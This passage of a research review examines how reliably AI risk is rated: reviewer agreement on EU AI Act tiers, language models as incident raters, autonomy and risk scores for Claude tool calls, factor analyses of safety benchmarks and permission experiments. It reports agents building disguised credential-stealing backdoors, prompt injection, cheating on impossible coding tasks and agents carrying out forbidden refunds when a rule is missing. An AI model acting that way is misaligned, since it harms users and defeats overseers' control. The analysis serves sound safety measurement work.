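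The institute's figures also illustrate why raters need to work independently. Five language models voted on each product's tier, and two human reviewers then checked every result. The reviewers kept the models' tier for 501 of the 559 startups, which is 90% agreement, and the published counts give a kappa of 0.84. But the reviewers had seen the models' answers before they judged, so the kappa measures how often they accepted a suggestion. They moved 49 startups from high-risk to low-risk and none from a lower tier to high-risk. The models may have missed no high-risk startups, or the reviewers may have checked high-risk labels more carefully than lower ones.

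Official guidance could settle some of these cases. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, after the institute had finished its analysis. Companies have some time to apply them before the postponed high-risk duties begin, which will be in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

People who classify their own systems report similar difficulties. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large industrial company a web tool that leads users through the Act's rules question by question. In the main test, 21 of 67 users had trouble with particular questions. The most common difficulty was deciding whether another EU law requires an outside body to assess the product, which depends on the details of 20 separate laws. In the pilot, several people misread the question about prohibited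 practices and considered how someone might misuse the system, although the question was about its intended purpose. Each participant rated a different system, so the study identifies sources of disagreement but cannot measure its extent.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports how five experts in AI ethics classified the same two systems. All five put a tool that ranks job applicants in the high-risk tier. For software that analyses medical scans and predicts body statistics from them, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell, so only three of the ten pairs of experts agreed. The researchers chose the second system because the fact that determines its tier is open to dispute, so the two cases show that agreement can be complete or low, but not how often either happens.

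The same experts scored 37 legal requirements that a language model had written for these systems. On correctness, pairs of experts agreed on whether a requirement's score was good or poor 91% of the time, yet alpha was −0.13. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, so chance alone would produce about as much agreement, and some experts gave 5s much more often than others. Similarly, if a company's reviewers rated almost every deployment "medium", their percent agreement would be high, but the ratings would hardly distinguish one deployment from another.

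### Incident reports and language models as raters

Researchers who study AI failures increasingly use language models to sort large numbers of news reports and documents into categories. Several teams have compared the models' classifications with people's. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, asked whether each report described the kind of harm they wanted to count, such as an injury involving a self-driving car. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, asked whether passages from company documents acknowledged a risk from AI. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators and a model sorted responses to incidents into 32 categories. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers and a model identified the work tasks involved in each incident.

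| What the raters judged | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries from self-driving cars (Mengesha and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm (Mengesha and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Company statements about risk (Saeri and colleagues) | 0.43 to 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| Responses to incidents (*When AI Fails, What's Next?*) | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
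| Work tasks in incidents (*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*) | 0.89 | 0.76, later 0.97 |

In the first four rows, models tend to agree with people more than people agree with one another. The last row needs more caution because the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on 100 incidents, improved its instructions, and tested it again on the same 100. The rise from 0.76 to 0.97 may partly reflect instructions that suit those incidents particularly well, and only a new sample could show whether it does.

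Mengesha and colleagues call their comparison a sanity check because it rests on three or four human raters per topic and one run of one model. They also suspect that one rater who agreed perfectly with the model had seen its labels. Some individual results were weaker than the overall figures suggest. On whether a report about a self-driving car described the right kind of event, people agreed with one another at 0.80 but with the model at only 0.51.

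Raters agree more on some categories than on others. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed. This resembles the CSET result, in which people agreed more about a system's impact than about its autonomy. Reports usually describe consequences, but readers often have to infer how the system works. Severity may be easier to rate for the same reason. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has a language model rate the severity of 13 kinds of harm, and its developers say the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

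If a model agrees with each of two people more than they agree with each other, it could be because the model is more accurate than they are. Suppose half of the reports describe the harm in question, each person judges 85% of the reports correctly, the model judges 95% correctly, and all their mistakes are unrelated. The two people will agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the reports, which gives a kappa of 0.49. The model will agree with each person on 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%, which gives a kappa of 0.63.

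But the calculation also holds if "correctly" means "as most people would". A model that reliably gives the popular answer will agree with individual raters more than they agree with one another, even when the popular answer is wrong. The kappas in the table fit both explanations.

### Coders who almost always agreed

Raters can reach near-perfect agreement even about autonomy. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft software developers where they did and did not want AI in their work, then placed 1,535 of the answers on a scale of accepted autonomy. At level 1, the developer wants no AI. At level 2, AI may only make suggestions. At level 3, AI may do the work, but the developer has to approve the result. At level 4, AI goes ahead unless the developer objects, and at level 5, it works with almost no human involvement.

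Three language models from different companies coded every answer, and the majority decided each code. As a check, two researchers independently coded the answers of 67 developers. Weighted kappa was 0.94 between the two researchers, and 0.95 and 0.92 between each researcher and the models' majority. Alpha across the two researchers and the models' majority was 0.93.

The coding rules probably explain much of the difference from the CSET experiment. Coders worked through a fixed series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the developer refused all AI for the task, and stopped at the first match. A table listed phrases that count as a refusal, a demand for approval and so on. Coders could give an answer between two levels a label such as "L2–L3" instead of choosing one. The statistic also gives little weight to small disagreements. It squares the distance between levels, so on a five-level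 scale a disagreement of one level receives a sixteenth of the maximum penalty.

The task was also different, because the coders rated what developers wrote about the autonomy they would accept, not how much autonomy any AI system has. Every coder could read all the evidence in a short text, while evidence about a deployment may be spread across settings, contracts and staff habits.

A company could still use the method by telling its reviewers to rate an agent at level 4 or above if even one payment can go out without approval. Nearly everyone would then give the refund agent the same rating. If the rule instead required that most of the money paid out can go out without approval, reviewers might agree just as well on a lower level. Either rule would make the ratings reliable, so the company would need another reason to choose between them.

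### Agreement and validity

A rating cannot measure much if reviewers don't reasonably agree on it. When two reviewers put the same number of deployments in the high-risk class, kappa equals the correlation between their ratings. If the reviewers with a kappa of 0.33 are equally good and make unrelated mistakes, each one's ratings can correlate at most √0.33 ≈ 0.58 with whatever real property they are both trying to judge. Under the same assumptions, averaging the ratings of five such reviewers would raise reliability from 0.33 to about 0.71.

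Those assumptions fail if the raters share a prejudice. One of the systems in the CSET experiment only scores the quality of face photographs, and developers use the scores to judge how reliable an image is. Yet 64% of respondents said it posed a risk to fundamental rights. Aiken suspects they were thinking of public controversies about facial recognition. If the figure had been one percentage point higher, she would have counted the rating as consistent. Surveying more people from the same population would have made the figure more precise but no more accurate.

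Language models can share mistakes too. Choudhuri and colleagues used models from three companies because models of the same family may have learned the same errors. If each of three models is wrong about 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority answer will be wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority will still be wrong about 20% of the time, even though the models agree perfectly. Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the majority's error rate is probably somewhere in between. Using a single model, as when Claude rates the risk of other agents' tool calls, offers even less protection. Running it again tests its consistency, but it may repeat the same mistake every time.

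Experts can also agree with one another but disagree with other evidence. OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, publishes a ranking of the main risks in applications that use language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares the experts' ranking with one computed from recorded incidents. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so it could be no better than chance. The experts ranked prompt injection first. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. It ranked twelfth in the incident data, with an interval from fourth to eighteenth.

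The experts may overrate prompt injection because they hear about it constantly, or the incident records may undercount it because companies may never notice that hidden text misled their systems. A second panel of experts with the same training would probably produce a similar ranking, which wouldn't show which explanation is right. Researchers could help distinguish the two by planting hidden instructions in the texts that a sample of real applications read and counting how many applications follow them.

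## What structure appears when AI systems are measured?

Besides checking whether raters agree, researchers can gather evidence about an axis by measuring many systems in several ways, because indicators of a single attribute should rise and fall together. They have far more of this data on models, which they can test in a laboratory, than on the deployments that the frameworks rate.

### A million tool calls

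Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service that other companies use to build products on Claude. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong, and a risk of 10 means it could do substantial harm. Low autonomy means the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and high autonomy means it operates independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged both scores within each cluster.

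| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who ask for them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Security exercises in stealing credentials, disguised as ordinary development | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
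| Routine checks of a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most clusters have low risk, but their autonomy varies widely. Agents that sort customer service requests score above 6 for autonomy, so the refund agent probably would too, even though it is at level 1 on the scale based on task length.

The scatter plot of these clusters does show that Claude's autonomy and risk scores are distinct. Routine health checks, for example, average 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. If Claude had just given high scores to whatever looked alarming, the two scores would have risen together.

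The plot is much weaker evidence about how autonomy and risk are related in real deployments. Claude gave both scores, so there is no second method, which Campbell and Fiske's table requires. The researchers did not define the levels in detail and relied on Claude's general judgment, so they treat the scores as comparative indicators rather than precise measurements. They checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from inspecting customers' data. The two clusters about stealing keys and credentials sound very similar, yet their average risk differs by 2.7 points. The calls may have had different stakes, or Claude may have scored them inconsistently.

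High-risk calls are also rare, which weakens any correlation with risk. Suppose autonomy and risk correlate at 0.50 across all the ways companies might use agents, but risk varies only half as much among the uses in the sample. The standard formula for a restricted range then gives an expected correlation of 0.28 in the sample.

Many of the riskiest clusters are probably security tests. Anthropic also drops clusters with too few calls or customers. The high-risk, high-autonomy corner of the plot, described in the post as "sparsely populated but not empty", may therefore include tests that no customer depends on and omit unusual uses that matter a great deal.

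Risk and autonomy have a correlation of −0.47 across the ten clusters that the post names, but this is misleading. The researchers chose five clusters for their high risk and five for their high autonomy, which leaves out clusters that are low on both. This omission alone tends to produce a negative correlation.

Averaging risk across a cluster hides rare dangerous calls. If 990 calls in a cluster have a risk of 1 and ten have a risk of 9, the cluster's average is 1.08, so it appears among the safest. Counting calls also gives some deployments much more influence than others. A coding agent that makes 300 calls to fix one bug contributes a hundred times as many as a refund agent that makes three calls to answer an email. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample, but nobody can infer its share of deployments from that figure.

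### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows a better test of whether autonomy is a single dimension, because the researchers can follow whole sessions. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt Claude while it works.

People who have used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupt 5% of turns (stretches of work that end when Claude stops), while more experienced users interrupt about 9%.

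If a single variable, freedom from human involvement, lay behind both automatic approval and interruption, automatic approval would load positively on it and interruption negatively. Anything that raised the variable would then make automatic approval more common and interruptions rarer. Both became more common with experience, so experience cannot be acting through that variable alone. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test of a common cause compares the sizes of such changes with the loadings, but here the directions are enough to show this.

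Anthropic attributes the pattern to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. This change moves the agent up a level on the OECD's scale of action autonomy, from acting if a human agrees to acting unless a human vetoes. It would move the agent down a scale that counted how often people stop it.

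One could defend the single dimension by treating interruptions as a sign of autonomy, because nobody needs to interrupt an agent that waits for permission at every step. Both loadings would then be positive, and the contradiction would disappear. But the axis would no longer have the meaning intended in most frameworks, because an agent that its user stops every few minutes would count as more autonomous than one that its user leaves alone.

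These figures compare groups of users, so experience may not be the cause. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike the product may stop using it early. Even then, a single dimension would not fit the figures, because harder tasks would be raising interruptions through something other than autonomy. Following the same people over time would help settle the cause. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but an average of fewer than two sessions per person is too few to show how most of them changed their habits.

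Measures of autonomy also move in opposite directions as tasks get harder. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests less autonomy. But in data from other companies' products, the share of tool calls with some human involvement falls from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, which suggests more autonomy. This comparison is rougher because it mixes different products and because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

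### Deployments rated on several axes

A search of recent preprints found no factor or cluster analysis of deployed AI systems rated on several risk axes. The search did not cover public inventories of AI agents, which may contain ratings that someone could analyse.

The closest thing to such a dataset is in *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a standard format for listing an agent's components, permissions and risks. It rates 13 agents on autonomy and on the most dangerous tool each one can use. Seven rate high enough on both to fall in the quadrant it marks for priority review. But with 13 agents, a correlation between the two ratings would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and two ratings are too few to test for a latent variable. Cihon and colleagues rated five attributes, but for only ten applications.

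Collecting more ratings would not be enough, because a rubric can count one fact twice. Liu and colleagues score a hypothetical tool-using agent on ARC's twelve dimensions and give it a 3 on both system reach and data egress paths (the routes by which data can leave), in both cases because the agent calls outside services. Across hundreds of agents, the two scores would correlate mainly for that reason, and an analyst might name the resulting factor "external exposure".

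### A general factor for safe behaviour

Researchers have many more measurements of models, and some of them suggest a single dimension. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty, protecting privacy and accepting correction. Many scenarios pressured the model, for example by having a user insist that a weak business plan was good because they had startup experience. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations from 1 to 5.

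Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and the first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance, against 7.8% for the second. Only the first component passed parallel analysis, which compares the results with those from random data. Petrova and Burden liken this component to Spearman's g and conclude that alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as people intend, is a unified construct.

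Part of this factor is general capability. Across 19 of the models, the factor correlated 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If capability is related to every behaviour equally and only through the general factor, the average correlation between behaviours would fall from 0.54 to about 0.36 among equally capable models, leaving a smaller but still substantial general factor.

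Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may train for all these behaviours at once. A company that spends heavily on safety will probably improve its models' honesty and their resistance to manipulation together, even if the two are unrelated inside the model. The 24 models come from only nine companies, and the models available only through their developers score 4.05 on average, compared with 3.41 for models that anyone can download. This difference alone would make many behaviours correlate.

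Using Claude as the only grader could also have raised the correlations. In a check on 50 scenarios, the average human score correlated at 0.84 with Claude's, which suggests the scores are reasonable. But people and Claude rarely agreed on which failures had occurred. If Claude's overall impression influenced how it rated each behaviour (a halo effect), it could match people's overall scores and still make separate behaviours look more alike than they are.

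One behaviour, self-preservation, loaded negatively on the factor, and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with alignment in general. The loading was −0.11, which is too close to zero to support that suggestion in a sample of 24 models.

### Three factors from eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They studied more models and used eight safety benchmarks written by separate teams, with 5,067 usable questions. Item response theory estimates a model's ability from which questions it passes, accounting for each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers used it to give every model one ability score per benchmark, then factor-analysed the scores of the 134 models with complete data.

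A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance and fitted badly, scoring 0.32 on a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.06. Two factors accounted for 69% and three for 77%. The researchers prefer three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. But the methods for choosing the number of factors give different results, and even three factors do not bring the misfit below 0.06. The researchers do consider it a robust conclusion that there are at least two.

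The most convincing factor is refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward models for refusing harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and it correlates between −0.67 and −0.77 with the other two, since stricter models refuse more of both kinds of request.

Averaging such tests can hide most of the variation they measure. If two scores have equal variance and correlate at −0.70, their average captures only 15% of their combined variance, and the other 85% is in the difference between them. A very strict model and a very permissive one could therefore get the same average safety score, even though a company choosing between them would want to know which is stricter.

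A single factor can account for this trade-off, since it can have positive loadings on some tests and negative loadings on others. The main reason to add a second is the truthfulness factor, which has a correlation of 0.01 with refusal strictness. Its name is questionable, because only one of the two benchmarks that define it, TruthfulQA, tests truthfulness, while the other, Do-Not-Answer, tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise the loadings and are not necessarily validated constructs.

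### Is it the behaviour or the scoring?

Two of these three factors each correspond to a scoring method. Language models judge the answers on all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. On both benchmarks in the contextual harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a program looks for set phrases. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, as HarmBench does, so the two might have been expected to share a factor. Perhaps the program recognises the wording of some models' refusals but not others'. Rescoring the same answers with a language model would show whether AdvBench then moves to the refusal factor.

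In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48 to analyse. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

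Capability tests agreed well, whether they measured the same capability or different ones. For example, a reasoning test correlated about as strongly with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test. Capability tests therefore have convergent evidence but little discriminant evidence. Safety tests often lacked even convergent evidence, as two tests that shared the label "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" often had a correlation near or below zero. Refusal and over-refusal were the clearest case of two separate concepts, because tests of them had a strong negative relation, as HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard did.

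Desai and colleagues confirmed much of this with answers to individual questions. They predicted held-out answers using either one shared ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They compared the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised this probability by 0.012 for benchmarks of the same capability, by 0.032 for benchmarks of the same safety concept, and by 0.062 when a refusal benchmark was paired with an over-refusal benchmark.

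They also examined what makes two benchmarks agree, using benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. When they divided the benchmarks into three scoring formats, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When they used only two formats, tests judged by a language model and all other tests, the effect of format rose to 0.53 and the effect of concept disappeared. Similarly, scores for racial and gender bias on one benchmark agreed more than scores for the same kind of bias on different benchmarks.

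Safety tests can be sound and still agree only weakly. The researchers chose the labels, and a broad label such as "safety detection" may group tests that were never meant to measure the same thing. But some tests seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. In BBQ, a common test of bias, a model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more as reasoning tests do than as other bias tests do.

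### Inside a single benchmark

Even one benchmark can cover several dimensions. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, using published results for 81 models on 398 requests. Some requests are direct, some come inside a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

They hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. The best model with one dimension gave the actual responses a typical probability (geometric mean) of about 72%. With separate but correlated dimensions for direct, scenario and copyright requests, this rose to 77%. Using HarmBench's seven subject areas instead gave almost the same result.

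Copyright requests differ from the others. Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces a song or a novel depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, and much less on whether it refuses dangerous requests. Without the copyright requests, a second dimension still helped in all five random splits of the data, but the typical probability rose only from about 74.6% to 75.7%. The estimated correlation between refusing direct requests and refusing requests inside a scenario was 0.79. A single score for those two would lose some information but still give a fair idea of how strict a model is.

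The choice of dimensions also affected comparisons between companies. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on one overall refusal ability, 13 requests still favoured one company's models. When they matched the models separately for each of the three types of request, only one request did. Some of the apparent differences between companies on particular requests may therefore have come from combining three abilities in one score, although matching them separately could also have hidden some real differences.

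### Tests of agents

Benchmarks for agents are closer to deployments because the model has tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

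The three benchmarks ranked the 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well without refusing anything.

Wang and colleagues combined the three safety scores with two tests of knowledge and found no factor that passed parallel analysis, but this is weak evidence about whether a common factor exists. They used rank correlations, which gave a first eigenvalue of about 2.0, below the threshold of about 2.2. Ordinary correlations would have given about 2.4, which would have passed. Wang and colleagues consider the sample too small to support any claim about latent factors. In their early results, with seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02.

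One narrower attribute, willingness to help with harmful requests, does have good convergent evidence. After adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated 0.72 with safety on a separate test in which people use known tricks to get harmful answers. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but the correlation suggests that this willingness is partly the same attribute with and without tools.

### Training that spreads

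*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11, though chance alone would rarely produce more than 0.03. The first component accounted for 28.2% of the variance.

Such percentages are hard to compare between studies, because chance produces a larger first component when there are fewer tests or fewer models.

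| Study | First component's share | Share that chance would rarely exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 60% | 14% |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 28% | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, using ranks | 41% | 44% |

OpenAI's 28% exceeds what chance would produce, but Wang and colleagues' 41%, though larger, does not. Petrova and Burden's 60% could be so much higher than OpenAI's 28% because OpenAI compared only its own models, or because Petrova and Burden used one format and one grader.

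OpenAI's other evidence is an experiment in which Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of computing power. For one, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. That model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%.

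This is the best evidence that safe behaviours share causes, because the researchers changed something and saw the effect spread. The result fits a single cause, but it also fits Thomson's many small causes. Three tests got significantly worse, which a single cause can explain only if those tests have negative loadings. One or two of these declines could be false positives, though.

### From models to deployments

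None of these factors can distinguish two deployments of the same model. If a thousand deployments run on five models, the model's refusal strictness takes at most five values across them. All the other differences between deployments come from tools, permissions, instructions, users and staff.

Autonomy shows the problem most clearly. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design choice separate from capability, but Lassiter and Bent say that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The first figure is human working time and the second is the agent's running time, so they aren't directly comparable, but the contrast fits Anthropic's conclusion that people give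 models less autonomy than the models could handle.

Permissions can also reverse a ranking of models, so that the safer model is in the riskier deployment. Suppose model X wrongly pays 2% of refund requests and model Y wrongly pays 1%. One shop uses X with a limit of $20 per refund, and another uses Y with a limit of $2,000. If every wrong payment reaches the limit, the first shop loses $400 per thousand requests and the second loses $20,000.

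If companies give more freedom to models that do well on safety tests, the safest models could have the most serious incidents. An analyst who compared test scores with incident records might then conclude that the tests were worthless, or even that models with high scores were dangerous.

A test can also be stable and sensitive but give a company little information about its own deployment. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for organisations that have no suitable benchmark in their language. One language model plays a user, the model under test answers, and a third model grades the conversation. On eight Norwegian scenarios, the tool clearly separated ordinary models from copies with their refusals removed. After ten runs, scores were stable to within about one point out of 100.

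The model under test explained 52% of the variance in scores, but the simulated user explained 28% and the grader 25%. (Each figure leaves out the variance that the other two explain, so they need not add up to 100%.) Real users of a public service may behave quite differently from the simulated one. Gautam and colleagues say their checks do not show that the score reflects safety in Norwegian public services. When they compared two models for such a service, Borealis and Gemma 3, which was safer depended on the scenario type and the risk measure.

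Researchers could test how far results about models carry over from one deployment to another by making test copies of 40 real deployments, each with its own tools, limits and typical requests, and running the same five models in all of them. If the models ranked in the same order by failure rate in nearly every deployment, a shop could use general safety tests to choose a model, even if its payment limit affected the total risk more than the choice of model did. If the order kept changing, the shop would have to test the models in its own system.

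Test copies leave out the real staff and customers, so researchers would also need records from several hundred live deployments. They should sample whole deployments rather than individual tool calls. Anthropic cannot do this alone for other companies' products, because it cannot reliably connect separate requests into sessions or see whether a person reviews the agent's work afterwards. The companies that run the agents would have to supply their settings, logs and incident records. The people who rate autonomy should not also rate risk, and each attribute that a framework treats as latent needs at least four indicators. Including several deployments of each model would help separate the model's influence from that of its setting. If approval beforehand and interruption during the work then turned out to be separate dimensions, as the Claude Code figures suggest, a framework should rate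 them separately.

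## Are the axes useful if they are only labels?

Nobody has yet run that study of several hundred live deployments, and companies have to decide now which agents to check most carefully. An axis can help them even if it measures no hidden attribute, just as a library's shelf marks help readers find books without measuring anything about them.

### The case for practical labels

Suppose the online shop runs 40 agents, and its only reviewer has time to examine ten properly. If a form records who approves payments and how quickly somebody can reverse a mistake, the reviewer knows to examine the refund agent before the one that writes product descriptions. The form also gives the shop's lawyer and its engineers the same words for the same facts. It is useful in both ways even if the answers have no common cause, which is why Mökander and colleagues judge a classification by whether it suits its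 purpose.

Some philosophers defend the same pluralism about nature. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), John Dupré argued that people can legitimately sort living things in many ways for different purposes. Botanists put garlic and onions in one genus, while cooks keep them apart because swapping them could ruin a dish. Both groupings rest on real properties of the plants.

Similarly, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that a database can sort AI failures both by cause and by harm, because the two classifications help answer different questions. But they think legal definitions have to be reconciled across jurisdictions, because those definitions determine what companies must do. Risk tiers that carry legal duties are more like those definitions than like a database's categories.

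When axes describe design settings, developers can also change those settings directly. If the reviewer decides that the refund agent acts too freely, the shop can lower the $200 limit right away. If the shop instead had a high score on a computed factor, it would have to work out what to change. Feng and colleagues want an outside body to issue "autonomy certificates" so that other developers and agents would know how a certified agent behaves.

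Realists reply that labels may fail on new cases. In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the example of jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of jade tested so far was jadeite, the results give no reason to expect the same of nephrite. Richard Boyd, another philosopher, explained that some categories do support predictions because a mechanism keeps their members' properties together, as common descent and interbreeding do for a species.

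"Fully autonomous" could be like "jade", which is one name for two different minerals. A company's fully autonomous agents might never cause trouble because all of them only check whether servers are running, and that would be little evidence about a trading agent with the same label. Categories can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of technical methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

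Still, a label such as a payment limit can have a stable basis without a latent variable. The realist's objection applies when someone uses a label to predict harm, and researchers can test those predictions.

### Do higher ratings go with more harm?

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to record autonomy in agent failures. They collected 487 public reports, including 336 in which an agent built on generative AI took the action itself. They rated how much autonomy each agent showed and recorded whether anyone suffered real harm. The middle column here adds up two of their categories: attacks outside research, and failures without an attacker.

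| Autonomy | Reports | Share from attacks or spontaneous failures | Share with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

Harm seems to rise steeply with autonomy mostly because the last column follows the middle one. The other reports come from researchers who found or demonstrated a weakness, and those almost never involve a victim. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level the same mix of report types, using all 487 reports, the shares with harm became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. The second figure depends heavily on three reports.

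The ratings also describe what happened, so they are not predictions. An agent that deletes a database without asking gets a higher level partly for doing so. The registry also can't be used to test an affordances axis, because the agent's tool access is unknown in all 487 reports.

Even perfect coding of incidents would leave out how many agents ran without one. Suppose a million agents that need approval produce 50 reported incidents, and a thousand fully autonomous agents produce five. The first group has ten times as many reported incidents, but each agent in the second is 100 times as likely to have one. If journalists are also 20 times as likely to report a fully autonomous agent's failure, that agent is actually five times as likely to fail. Without the number of deployments and the reporting rates, the 55 incidents are consistent with almost any conclusion about which group is riskier.

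*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI incident databases in general. Mengesha and colleagues call the missing quantity exposure, the opportunity for harm to occur. A count of deployments is only a rough substitute, because an agent that makes a thousand payments a day has more opportunities to cause harm than one that makes ten. Reporting is also uneven, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

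A shared vocabulary would at least let researchers pool their records, but they don't have one yet. For example, level 1 is the most autonomous on the scale in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, while most scales for agents run in the opposite direction.

### Experiments that changed permissions

Experiments avoid the missing-deployments problem because the researchers know how often each agent ran. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office and engineering tasks in a simulator. They varied whether a forbidden action was technically possible and whether the agent's working notes still contained the rule against it. They counted a run as a loss of control only if a forbidden action took effect.

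| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rule still in the notes | 0% | 9% |
| Rule missing | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the definition, since an impossible action cannot take effect. They are still the best argument for an axis based on permissions, because removing a permission works whatever the model does. The right-hand column shows the limits of such an axis, since agents with identical permissions broke the rules six times as often when the rule was missing.

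A follow-up included a customer refund task in which paying out the money was forbidden. With the rule missing and pressure to finish, agents paid in 12 of 25 runs, but they never paid when the rule was restored. Across all ten follow-up tasks, violations occurred in 30% to 92% of runs, depending on the model, when the rule was missing. These rates do not estimate failures in real companies, because the researchers removed the rules on purpose. Restoring the rules is also less reliable than the follow-up suggests, given the 9% violation rate in the main experiment.

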